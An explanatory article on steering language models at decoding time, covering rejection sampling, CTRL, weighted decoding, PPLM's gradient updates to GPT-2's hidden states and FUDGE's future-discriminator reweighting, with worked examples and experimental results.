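# Steering language models through token probabilities: PPLM, FUDGE and the access they require

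## How language models choose words, and how they were steered before PPLM

Controlled text generation means making a language model write text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a topic, a positive tone or a poetic metre. One way is to train the model on examples, but this changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes, and must be repeated for every new attribute. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which leaves the weights alone. It uses a small classifier to steer the text during generation by changing the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. FUDGE, a method from 2021, reweights each candidate word by a forecast of whether the finished text will have the attribute. Both methods intervene just before the model chooses its next word.

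### From scores to words

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Dathathri and colleagues steered, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose that the vocabulary held only three tokens and the text so far were "The soup was":

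| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66.5% |
| cold | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24.5% |
| superb | 0.0 | 1.00 | 9.0% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all three would change nothing. Adding a number b to one logit multiplies that token's odds by e to the power b.

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "hot". *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), explains that this tends to produce predictable, repetitive text. Sampling instead draws a token at random, often from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) and often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "hot" to 86.7%, and a temperature above 1 would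 make the probabilities more even.

The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes a fresh set of logits for the next position. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, where the bar means "given":

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

If "hot" has probability 0.665 and a full stop after it has probability 0.5, the model ends the sentence that way about one time in three (0.665 × 0.5). Neither term in the product measures whether the text as a whole will be cheerful or about politics.

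### The target distribution and the wasteful way to reach it

Steering aims at p(x|a), the probability of text x given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule, the standard identity for reversing a conditional probability, gives p(x|a) = p(x)p(a|x)/p(a). The denominator is the share of all the model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every x, so the rule shortens to a proportionality:

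p(x|a) ∝ p(x)p(a|x)

The language model supplies p(x), which keeps the text fluent. A discriminator, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute, supplies p(a|x). Suppose the model assigns a neutral sentence ten times the probability of a glowing one, and the discriminator gives the neutral sentence a 5% chance of being positive and the glowing one a 90% chance. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of 0.5 to 0.9, so the glowing sentence is now almost twice as probable as the neutral one. Nobody can do this multiplication for every possible text, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of only twenty tokens.

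Rejection sampling avoids the problem by drawing complete texts from the unsteered model, running the discriminator on each, and keeping a text with probability p(a|x). The kept texts follow p(x|a) exactly, provided the discriminator is right. Each draft has probability p(a) of being kept, so the expected number of drafts per kept text is 1/p(a). Annotators working for Dathathri and colleagues judged 11.1% of unsteered GPT-2 passages to be on a requested topic, or about nine drafts per success. For military topics the share was 4.4%, or about 23 drafts. Two unrelated attributes at 5% each would take 400 drafts. In domains with a strict structure, such as program code, the acceptance rate is often below 1%, as Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*.

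*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how wasteful rejection sampling can be. A model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability has to produce twenty zeros in a row. Rejection sampling, which draws complete strings until one passes, needs about a million strings on average. If a checker looks at each digit as it appears and has the model redraw the wrong ones, the model needs an average of only forty single-digit draws. The saving depends on a checker that can tell from an unfinished text whether success is still possible, which is trivial for a row of zeros but not for a positive review.

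Drawing a few texts and keeping the one that the discriminator scores highest is similar to rejection sampling but takes less computation. When Dathathri and colleagues tried this with unsteered GPT-2, sentiment accuracy rose from 19.3% to 41.5%. Topic accuracy rose only from 11.1% to 15.8%, and it fell for the topic of space. They attribute the larger gain in sentiment to the fact that negative passages, for example, are already fairly common, so a small batch will usually contain one. This explanation fits the negative half of the test better than the positive half, where accuracy rose from 3.7% to 28.1% even though it started lower than for any topic. The quality of the scorer probably mattered too, because a trained classifier ranked the sentiment samples and a plain word list ranked the topic samples.

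### Training the attribute into the model

Between 2017 and 2019, the more common approach was to train a model to produce text with the desired attribute directly. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) did this for movie reviews, controlling both the content and several properties of style.

Fine-tuning trains a finished general model further. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (weights) and asked people to pick the most positive of four continuations of a passage or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-2 towards continuations with a high predicted reward. Training on reward alone would have led to gibberish that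 the reward model happened to score highly, so the training objective subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's probabilities. With 5,000 comparisons per attribute, judges preferred the result to the original model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. However, each attribute needed its own data, training run and copy of the model.

CTRL is a single model that can be steered toward many attributes. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it from scratch, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text, and placed a label called a control code in front of every training sequence. The codes identified the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews with their star ratings, or individual Reddit forums. The model learned p(x|c), the probability of a text given its code, so a user steers it by typing a code before the prompt. Given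 the opening "A knife", the model describes a stabbing if the code is Horror and writes a favorable product review if the code is Reviews.

Training CTRL took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips and permanently fixed its list of codes. When Dathathri and colleagues later wanted to compare CTRL with PPLM on seven topics, they found no matching code for two of them, military and space.

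Training also fails to teach a model some attributes. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot with control labels and could set its share of questions anywhere from 1.4% to 97.7%. The same technique barely taught it to stay on the subject of the other speaker's last remark. Staying on subject depends on how two texts relate, which is harder to learn than whether a text contains a question mark.

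### A fixed bonus for listed words

Weighted decoding leaves the model as it is and adds attribute scores to the logits before the next token is drawn. An early version comes from Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), whose poetry generator *Hafez* scored each candidate word w as

score(w) = score of the line so far + log p(w) + Σ λᵢfᵢ(w)

Each fᵢ is a feature of the word, such as its length, its sentiment or whether it is on a list, and each λᵢ is the weight given to that feature. Words the user asked for got a bonus of 5, and words the user banned got −5. A bonus of 5 multiplies a word's odds by about 148. In the soup example, it would raise the probability of "superb" from 9% to 94%.

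The bonus is also the same at every step, which causes the repetition. A listed word that has just appeared gets the same bonus at the next step, even though the topic is already well established. Related words not on the list get no bonus. *Hafez* therefore had a separate feature for repeated words, and when Ghazvininejad and colleagues retuned the system using users' star ratings, the new settings favored less repetition.

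See and colleagues found the same effect in chatbots. A bonus on question words could produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?", and a penalty on them also discouraged harmless sentences like "I'm learning how to knit". When asked about going out for coffee, the chatbot gave a sensible reply mentioning Starbucks if the weight was moderate, but a list of drinks if it was high. See and colleagues concluded that weighted decoding can force almost any word-level feature into the text, at the risk that the text stops making sense.

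Dathathri and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 by multiplying the probability of every word on a topic list by eleven before renormalising. Annotators found 35.7% of the passages on topic, well above the figure for the unsteered model, but the share of distinct words fell from 0.37 to 0.29. For sentiment, the researchers replaced the list with a classifier that scored the text so far plus each candidate token, which applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. This did not help, as 18.9% of passages had the right sentiment, against 19.3% without steering. A likely reason is that one more token seldom changes how a classifier rates the words already written.

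### Three levels of access

These techniques require different levels of access to the model. Fine-tuning and PPLM need white-box access, which covers the weights, the hidden states and the gradients (measures of how a small change inside the model would alter its output). Weighted decoding needs only logit access, the ability to read and change the next-token scores. Rejection sampling works with text-only access, where the user sends text and receives text, because users can run the discriminator on their own machines. A trained CTRL model also works with text-only access, because its control codes are part of the input.

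People who audit AI models classify access a little differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Its grey-box level is wider than logit access because it can include hidden activations as well as token probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that some commercial services offer less than logit access, returning scores for only the top few tokens, perhaps five. Seeing five scores out of fifty thousand is useful for inspecting a model, but it does not let anyone change the other scores.

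### Measuring whether steering worked

A method can usually strengthen the attribute if it lets the prose get worse, so an evaluation has to measure both. Human ratings are the most direct measure. In the PPLM experiments, three annotators rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5 and compared passages in pairs for the attribute, with "both" and "neither" as permitted answers. More recent work, such as *C³TG* (2025), has raters score attribute relevance, fluency and diversity on similar five-point scales. But human rating is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the most positive of four continuations themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time.

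Classifier accuracy is the share of texts in which a separately trained classifier detects the attribute. It needs a baseline because even unsteered text can score well. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 52.2% for sentiment by classifier but 19.3% by human judgement, largely because a classifier with two labels must label a neutral passage either positive or negative. The score also depends on which classifier is used. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) measured one later steering system at 97.6% with one sentiment classifier and 81.0% with another. Broken text can also distort the score, since a classifier may give gibberish a default label, a fault that *The Illusion of Control* (2026) documents.

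Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. A second language model assigns a probability to each token in the text, and perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. If every token had probability one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent text, but *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) warns that repetitive text also scores well because it is easy to predict. The text from the failed sentiment steering above had a perplexity of 31.7, better than the 42.1 of unsteered GPT-2, but its wording was less varied.

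Good but unusual writing can also get a poor (high) perplexity score. Lorandi and Belz measured a perplexity of 1,911 for Falcon 40B Instruct, a model trained to follow written requests, and 30 for PPLM. The two models scored almost the same on a related measure that corrects for how rare the individual words are.

For this reason, researchers usually report perplexity together with Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat saw the cat" has three different words out of five, so its Distinct-1 is 0.6, and three different pairs out of four, so its Distinct-2 is 0.75. The score falls as a sample grows, because words recur, so it is only comparable between samples of similar size.

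Since then, researchers have also used language models to evaluate outputs. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a model rates fluency from 1 to 5 and labels sentiment, topic and formality, with instructions for handling broken text. Results from different papers are still hard to compare. When Lorandi and Belz ran twelve systems, including PPLM and CTRL, on the same prompts with the same sets of classifiers, most of the results were worse than the original papers had reported.

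## PPLM (2019): steering through the model's hidden states

Weighted decoding with a word list promotes only the listed words. PPLM, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Uber AI, acts earlier in the computation. It changes the logits only indirectly, by altering the hidden states the model has stored for the text so far and having the model compute new logits from them.

### One step of generation

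GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that process the text one after another. The PPLM experiments use a version with 345 million parameters and 24 layers. Each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with the stored keys to determine how much of each stored value to use. Earlier text affects later text only through these keys and values, which total about 49,000 numbers per token across all 24 layers. Dathathri and colleagues call the whole store H, and PPLM steers the model by changing it.

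Suppose a user wants a text about science that begins "The potato". PPLM chooses the next token as follows:

1. The model runs forward on the text so far and produces logits for the next token.
2. An attribute model uses this output to calculate log p(a|x), the log-probability that the text is about science.
3. A backward pass through the layers calculates the gradient of this score with respect to H, that is, its sensitivity to each stored number.
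4. PPLM moves H a small distance in the direction that raises the score. It repeats the scoring, the gradient and the move until it has made 3 to 10 updates.
5. The model runs forward again with the altered H and produces new logits.
6. PPLM turns these into probabilities, blends them with the original ones and draws a token from the ten most probable.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖ᵞ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

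ΔH, the total change to H, starts at zero for each new token, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. The step size α sets the control strength, and an α of zero gives ordinary GPT-2. If γ is 1, every update has length α, however steep the gradient. PPLM does this scaling separately for each layer.

With word lists, PPLM divides the gradient by the largest gradient size so far in the passage instead of the current size. This keeps updates small where a listed word would be out of place. The aim is for such a word to appear somewhere in the passage, not at every step. PPLM also limits these updates to the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which Dathathri and colleagues found gave more fluent text. The altered H carries over to the next token, so the text gradually moves towards the topic.

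Changing H can also raise the probability of words that aren't on the topic's word list, if the model associates them with the topic. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Unsteered GPT-2 might have written those words anyway, so the sample illustrates the effect without proving it.

PPLM is based on an earlier method for generating images. Plug and Play Generative Networks (2017) combined an image generator with a classifier and followed gradients while adding random noise, which approximates sampling from the target distribution. Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019), in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, acknowledge that PPLM differs from that sampler in important ways. Its update formula has no noise term, and it has no step that accepts or rejects a move, so its texts are not guaranteed to follow p(x|a)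 exactly.

### Word lists and classifiers as attribute models

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, which is just a list and needs no training. Its score is the log of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

The space list has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "star". Uber AI's code drops any word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, because the formula needs one probability for each word.

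The largest terms dominate a sum like this, so one common word can outweigh the others. ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022), an independent replication, tried a list of "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the text was about sport. Giving the rarer words more weight in the sum moved the text towards technical subjects. Words with several meanings also cause problems. When Dathathri and colleagues steered a passage about pizza towards space, GPT-2 described a restaurant with an "outdoor space space".

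Sentiment is harder to capture in a list, so the other attribute model is a classifier with a single layer. It averages the language model's final hidden states over all tokens and computes a weighted sum for each label. Each hidden state has 1,024 numbers, so each label needs only 1,025 parameters, including one constant. Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on SST-5, a collection of sentences from film reviews with five grades of sentiment, and steered the generated text towards "very positive" or "very negative".

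The classifier needs the next token as input to score it, but sampling a token blocks the gradient, because the choice of token doesn't change gradually with H. PPLM instead uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. It averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average to the model as if it were the next token. This average changes gradually with H, so the gradient can pass through it.

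*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) warns that language models are never trained on such blends, and that generating text from them quickly destroys fluency. This applies only partly to PPLM, which uses the blend to calculate the gradient and then continues with a real token. But a gradient that passes through an unfamiliar input may point in a poor direction, and Dathathri and colleagues themselves describe the blend as a biased estimate of the next token.

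### Keeping the text fluent

If PPLM followed the attribute score alone, it would soon produce nonsense. The classifier was trained on real sentences, so its scores are unreliable for hidden states that no real sentence would produce. The updates will still move toward those states if that raises the score. The classifier can then label a text positive with near certainty when no reader would call it positive. Madotto, Molino and Liu give "great great great great great" as an example. Image classifiers have the same weakness and will confidently label patterns that people cannot recognise as anything.

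PPLM uses the original model to hold the text back in two ways. During the updates, it subtracts a penalty from the attribute score. The penalty is 0.01 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered next-token distribution p̃ has moved from the original distribution p:

KL = Σ p̃(w) log( p̃(w) / p(w) )

After the updates, PPLM draws the token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

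final probability of w ∝ p̃(w)ᵍ × p(w)¹⁻ᵍ

The experiments used a weight g between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 means using only the steered model and 0 means using only the original.

In the soup example, let "superb" be the only word on the list, and suppose that the updates raise its probability from 9% to 60%. With g at 0.9, the blend gives:

| Token | Original | After the updates | After blending |
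|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 66.5% | 30% | 34.9% |
| cold | 24.5% | 10% | 11.8% |
| superb | 9.0% | 60% | 53.3% |

The attribute score rises by 1.90, from −2.41 to −0.51. The KL divergence is 0.81, so the penalty offsets only 0.008 of that gain. Both guards have little effect on a plausible word like this one. They restrain implausible words more, but still fairly weakly. If a token is a million times less likely than a rival under the original model, that model's one-tenth weight in the blend cuts the token's odds against the rival by a factor of only about four.

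A large step size can still degrade the text despite these safeguards. With a step size of 0.005, a text about the potato steered toward science was an ordinary description of the vegetable. At 0.01 it cited researchers from Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.05 it repeated the word "experiment" over and over. Dathathri and colleagues found they could prevent such loops by stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens.

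The attribute model can also rank finished samples. PPLM can generate ten passages, discard those with low Distinct-n scores as too repetitive, and keep the ones that the attribute model scores highest.

### The experiments on topic and sentiment

Dathathri and colleagues compared GPT-2 with neither steering nor ranking, with each alone, and with both, to separate the effects of the two. In the topic test, each version wrote 420 passages, three for every combination of seven topics and twenty neutral openings such as "In summary". In the sentiment test, each version wrote 90 passages from fifteen openings such as "The chicken" and "The lake". Three annotators decided by majority whether each passage had the intended topic or sentiment, and the fluency scores are average ratings out of 5.

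| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from steering. The word list was effective for steering but barely helped in selecting good passages, probably because ranking by the list rewards only the listed words, while the gradient passes through GPT-2, which has learned which other words go with them. Success varied by topic: with steering and reranking together, 69.4% of politics passages were on topic but only 27.2% of military ones. For computers, the share of passages on topic rose from 8.3% to 64.4%.

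The sentiment results are more mixed than the averages suggest. Steering alone raised the share of positive passages from 3.7% to 41.5%, but negative passages went only from 34.8% to 37.8%. In a separate clickbait test, steering alone slightly lowered the success rate, from 36.3% to 33.3%. It also clearly damaged the prose, which had a fluency score of 2.79. Perplexity did not reflect this damage and, at 41.8, was slightly better than that of unsteered GPT-2.

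Steering and reranking worked much better together, reaching 74.8% for positive passages, 72.6% for negative ones and 60.7% for clickbait. Reranking alone reached 28.1% for positive passages, which is close to its maximum, because if 3.7% of unsteered passages are positive, a batch of ten will contain at least one only about 31% of the time. Steering raises that chance by making positive passages more common, and the repetition filter removes some of the damaged text.

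### Comparisons with trained models and weighted decoding

Dathathri and colleagues then compared PPLM, using both steering and reranking, with three other methods: CTRL, weighted decoding and the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had fine-tuned for positive sentiment. PPLM's score changes from row to row because annotators judged it again for each comparison, sometimes on fewer attributes.

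| Rival | Attribute | Rival's success | PPLM's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Topic | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Topic | 35.7% | 47.8% |
| CTRL | Sentiment | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 18.9% | 61.1% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Positive sentiment | 13.3% | 84.4% |

PPLM and CTRL performed about equally well. CTRL generated only 30 passages for the sentiment comparison, so its lead amounts to 23 successes against 21. The two models' fluency ratings were also similar. Matching CTRL was still a good result for PPLM, because CTRL is larger and was expensive to train.

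The comparison with weighted decoding gives PPLM some advantage, because its outputs were selected from ten samples and those of weighted decoding were not. Steering without reranking still scored higher than weighted decoding, at 46.9% for topic and 39.6% for sentiment, though annotators did not compare the two directly. Weighted decoding scored higher on two of the seven topics, with 63.3% for legal text and 33.3% for military text, compared with 40.6% and 27.2% for PPLM in the main experiment.

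The result for the fine-tuned model is hard to reconcile with the 88% preference that Ziegler and colleagues measured for it. Dathathri and colleagues report its success rate as 13.3% in one table and 26.7% in another. An automatic classifier rated 77.8% of its passages positive, but their perplexity was very high, at 217. The model may have performed poorly on openings of two or three words because Ziegler and colleagues had trained it to continue longer passages.

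PPLM's openings became a common test set. Four of the other eleven systems that Lorandi and Belz re-evaluated in 2026 had originally been tested on those openings.

### Steering away from toxic text

PPLM can also push a text away from an attribute by reversing the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on a public collection of toxic internet comments and steered GPT-2 away from what the classifier detected. Their prompts were ten trigger strings, which an attack method had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text, and three ordinary words for groups of people. Four volunteers labelled 50 passages per prompt, before and after steering.

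| Prompt | Toxic before | Toxic after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trigger strings | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

All ten trigger strings produced far less toxic text. For the ordinary words, none of the changes was statistically significant, and the number of toxic passages after "Blacks" rose by one. The ordinary words had produced so few toxic passages to begin with that 50 samples could not have revealed a moderate improvement.

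The trigger strings may also be relatively easy to counter. An attacker tunes each string to one exact state of the model, so almost any change to the hidden states might weaken it. Dathathri and colleagues did not test this with random changes to H. The volunteers labelled toxicity but not fluency, so it is unclear how readable the detoxified text was. Reversing the gradient would make text more toxic, a risk that Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge.

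### Tuning and replication

PPLM has many settings, and they interact. The ICLR Blog Track replication tested 400 random combinations of four of them and found that the settings that made the text more fluent, as measured by lower perplexity, also tended to make it more repetitive. When the replicators reran the military example on "The potato" with the default settings, only one of three texts contained a military word. After tuning, all three did, but the military content had little to do with potatoes.

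The published code may be part of the trouble. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn on their code page that the main version uses a different copy of GPT-2 and a different classifier from those in the paper, and that the best settings differ by a factor of about five. Anyone who used the paper's settings with the main version would have tested a badly tuned PPLM.

Other findings from the replication are harder to attribute to settings. A list of question words never produced a question, but starting the text with "What" often did. A list of fifty machine-learning terms produced vaguely technical text, while the opening sentence "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" produced text about machine learning without any steering. The replicators judged these cases by reading examples, without a formal rating, but found the differences clear enough to conclude that the prompt influenced the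 topic more than the word list did.

"Plug and Play Language Models" also describes an attempt to simplify text by steering toward a list of the thousand most common English words. The share of words from the list rose from 61% to 79%. The steered text scored as easier to read than unsteered text on two readability formulas and harder on two others. Steering changed word choice but did not reliably shorten sentences or simplify their construction.

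### The cost of backward passes, and a faster version for dialogue

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) estimates that PPLM takes four times the model's normal computation per token. This assumes a single update and counts the ordinary forward pass, a backward pass that takes as much computation as two forward passes, and a second forward pass. By the same arithmetic, the three updates that Dathathri and colleagues used with word lists take ten times the normal computation, and the ten updates they used with classifiers take 31 times. The classifier's extra pass for the blended token adds to this, and generating ten samples to keep the best one multiplies the total by ten.

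Steering with PPLM does not clearly save computation over rejection sampling. It cuts the number of drafts needed per on-topic passage from about nine to about two, but each steered draft takes as much computation as ten ordinary ones. However, rejection sampling needs a scorer that can reliably recognise an on-topic passage, while PPLM can steer with a word list that is too unreliable for that purpose.

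Slow generation matters most in conversation, where a user is waiting for a reply. Two of PPLM's developers later joined a team that applied it to DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) reports a speed of 148.5 seconds per token on a single graphics card, so a twenty-token reply would take about 50 minutes. This is far slower than the number of passes would suggest, and the implementation is probably partly responsible.

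Their solution was to run PPLM in advance and train a small add-on to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. They took about 1,100 openings from 100 conversations and had PPLM write replies with each of six attributes: positive, negative, question, business, sport, and science and technology. They then trained one set of adapters per attribute on these replies, using 80% of the openings and keeping the rest for testing. An adapter is a small network that sits on top of a layer and adds a correction to its output:

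adapter(o) = o + ReLU( LN(o) × W₁ ) × W₂

Here o is the layer's output, LN rescales it to a standard range, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁ compresses the result to a smaller size and W₂ expands it again. Training changes only W₁ and W₂, which add less than 1.5% to the model's parameters for each attribute. Generating a reply no longer requires gradients and takes 0.123 seconds per token, about 1,200 times faster than PPLM.

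The adapters also controlled the text better than the method they imitated. A separate classifier found the right attribute in 70.0% of their replies, against 49.5% for PPLM. Human judges also rated the adapters higher on attribute control and saw no significant difference in how human the replies sounded. Perplexity improved from 45.9 to 41.6. One possible reason is that the team trained the adapters on selected replies, generating ten candidates with PPLM each time and keeping the one that best matched the attribute.

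The gain came with a loss of variety, with Distinct-1 falling from 0.24 to 0.17. The adapters relied on a few words, such as "horrible" and "terrible" for negative replies. When one speaker described putting up Christmas lights, the negative adapter answered, "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." Madotto and colleagues found that replies were most natural in open-ended conversation and could seem abrupt when the previous remark called for a particular answer. Business was a difficult topic because its typical words, such as "car" and "store", are also common in other topics.

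Distillation also loses some of PPLM's flexibility. A PPLM user can write a new word list and steer with it immediately, but an adapter needs a set of PPLM replies and a training run for each new attribute. Both methods require white-box access to the model.

Researchers have continued to steer hidden states by gradient. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Xu (2025) steered models to write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a classifier on 2,000 pairs of responses with and without reasoning steps, and used it to score the hidden state at a chosen layer. If the score is too low, the method follows the gradient to raise it past a threshold. It replaces PPLM's KL penalty with a penalty on distance from the original hidden state, and adds the random noise that PPLM left out. On a set of school mathematics problems,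 it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, from 11.3% to 18.2%. The best of five other steering methods reached 16.8%.

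## FUDGE (2021): reweighting each token by a forecast of the finished text

In the PPLM experiments, reweighting each candidate token with an ordinary sentiment classifier worked no better than not steering GPT-2 at all. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) also reweights tokens with a classifier and needs no gradients from the base model, but its classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the desired attribute if the model continues from a given token.

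### The rule for one token

Call the text so far the prefix, and let w be a candidate for the next token. Given that the finished text will have attribute a, the probability of w is

p(w | prefix, a) = p(a | prefix + w) × p(w | prefix) / p(a | prefix)

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to one token instead of a whole text. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so FUDGE can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 1:

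p(w | prefix, a) ∝ p(a | prefix + w) × p(w | prefix)

The base model supplies p(w | prefix), its ordinary next-token probability. The other factor is the forecast from the classifier, which is called a future discriminator.

Suppose that the prefix is "Do you", the user wants a formal text, and the model has only three tokens to choose from:

| Token | Base probability | Forecast of a formal text | Product | New probability |
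|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 70% |
| wanna | 30% | 5% | 0.015 | 4% |
| prefer | 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 26% |

The products add up to 0.345, and dividing each one by this total gives the new probabilities. The total is also the chance that the unsteered model would produce a formal text after "Do you". A token becomes more likely if its forecast is above 34.5% and less likely if it is below, so "want" gains even though its forecast is only 40%. "Prefer" has by far the highest forecast, but the unsteered model rarely uses it here, so its new probability is only 26%.

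In practice, FUDGE adds the log of the forecast to the token's logit, which has the same effect as multiplying the probability by the forecast. This makes FUDGE a form of weighted decoding. Unlike the fixed bonuses in a system like *Hafez*, a word's bonus in FUDGE depends on everything written so far.

The forecast can also favour words that make the attribute more likely to appear later. One passage that Yang and Klein steered towards space described a "mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The word list for space included "earth" but not "ship". The forecast may have favoured "ship" because it made a later mention of Earth more likely, though GPT-2 might have produced the word without steering.

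### Exact samples from a perfect forecast

Generating a text takes many such choices, so it is not obvious that the finished texts will follow the target distribution p(x|a). With perfect forecasts, they do. Let hᵢ be the forecast after the first i tokens of a text that is n tokens long. If we keep the denominator this time, FUDGE gives token i its base probability times hᵢ/hᵢ₋₁. The probability of the whole text is the product of these terms:

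[p(x₁) × h₁/h₀] × [p(x₂ | x₁) × h₂/h₁] × … × [p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) × hₙ/hₙ₋₁] = p(x) × hₙ/h₀

Every forecast from h₁ to hₙ₋₁ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these cancel, leaving hₙ/h₀. The forecast before any text exists, h₀, is p(a), the share of all the model's texts that have the attribute. The forecast for the finished text, hₙ, is p(a|x). The result is p(x)p(a|x)/p(a), which equals p(x|a).

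Rejection sampling produces the same distribution but discards many drafts, whereas reweighting with a perfect forecast needs only one. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, proved that for attributes a text either has or lacks, no other next-token probabilities produce this distribution. The formula is also well known in probability theory, where it conditions a random process on how it will end. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies it as a version of Doob's h-transform.

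The forecasts have to describe how the *unsteered* model would continue, even though FUDGE will keep steering after the current token. The later forecasts account for that steering, and the terms cancel only under this definition.

A perfect forecast is usually impractical to calculate because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that the calculation is #P-hard even for attributes as simple as an exact length or syllable count. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof constructs an artificial model that writes a string of random zeros and ones, then stops immediately if the string satisfies a chosen formula. The probability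 of stopping at that point is the share of all strings that satisfy the formula, so calculating the forecast would reveal the number of solutions. This worst-case result does not rule out good approximations for ordinary English.

Meng and colleagues bounded the error that imperfect forecasts can cause. If every forecast is within a factor δ of the true value, the KL divergence between the target distribution and the steered one is below (2L + 2) × ln δ for a text of L tokens. For an 80-token passage and forecasts within a factor of 1.1, the limit is 15.4, which is too loose to guarantee much. It drops to 2 × ln δ, or 0.19, if the forecasts are also consistent with one another, meaning that the average forecast over all next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities, equals the forecast for the prefix. In the example above, the forecast for "Do you" would have to be exactly 34.5%. Yang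 and Klein did not train their discriminators to meet this condition.

### Turning up the control strength

A user who finds the steering too weak can raise each forecast to a power, which is the same as multiplying its log by a constant. If the power is 3, the forecasts in the example become 0.064 for "want", 0.000125 for "wanna" and 0.729 for "prefer". After rescaling, the probability of "prefer" rises from 26% to 65%, that of "want" falls from 70% to 34%, and that of "wanna" falls to nearly zero.

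Cubing the forecasts will probably make the text more formal, but the sampling no longer follows Bayes' rule. Of all the formal texts that the base model would write after "Do you", 70% continue with "want". Exact sampling must preserve that share, but the cubed forecasts halve it because they favour tokens that make a formal text nearly certain over more common tokens that make one less certain.

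The cancellation also fails. Rescaling now divides by the sum of the new products, 0.111, but it would have to divide by the cube of 0.345, which is 0.041, to cancel against the previous step.

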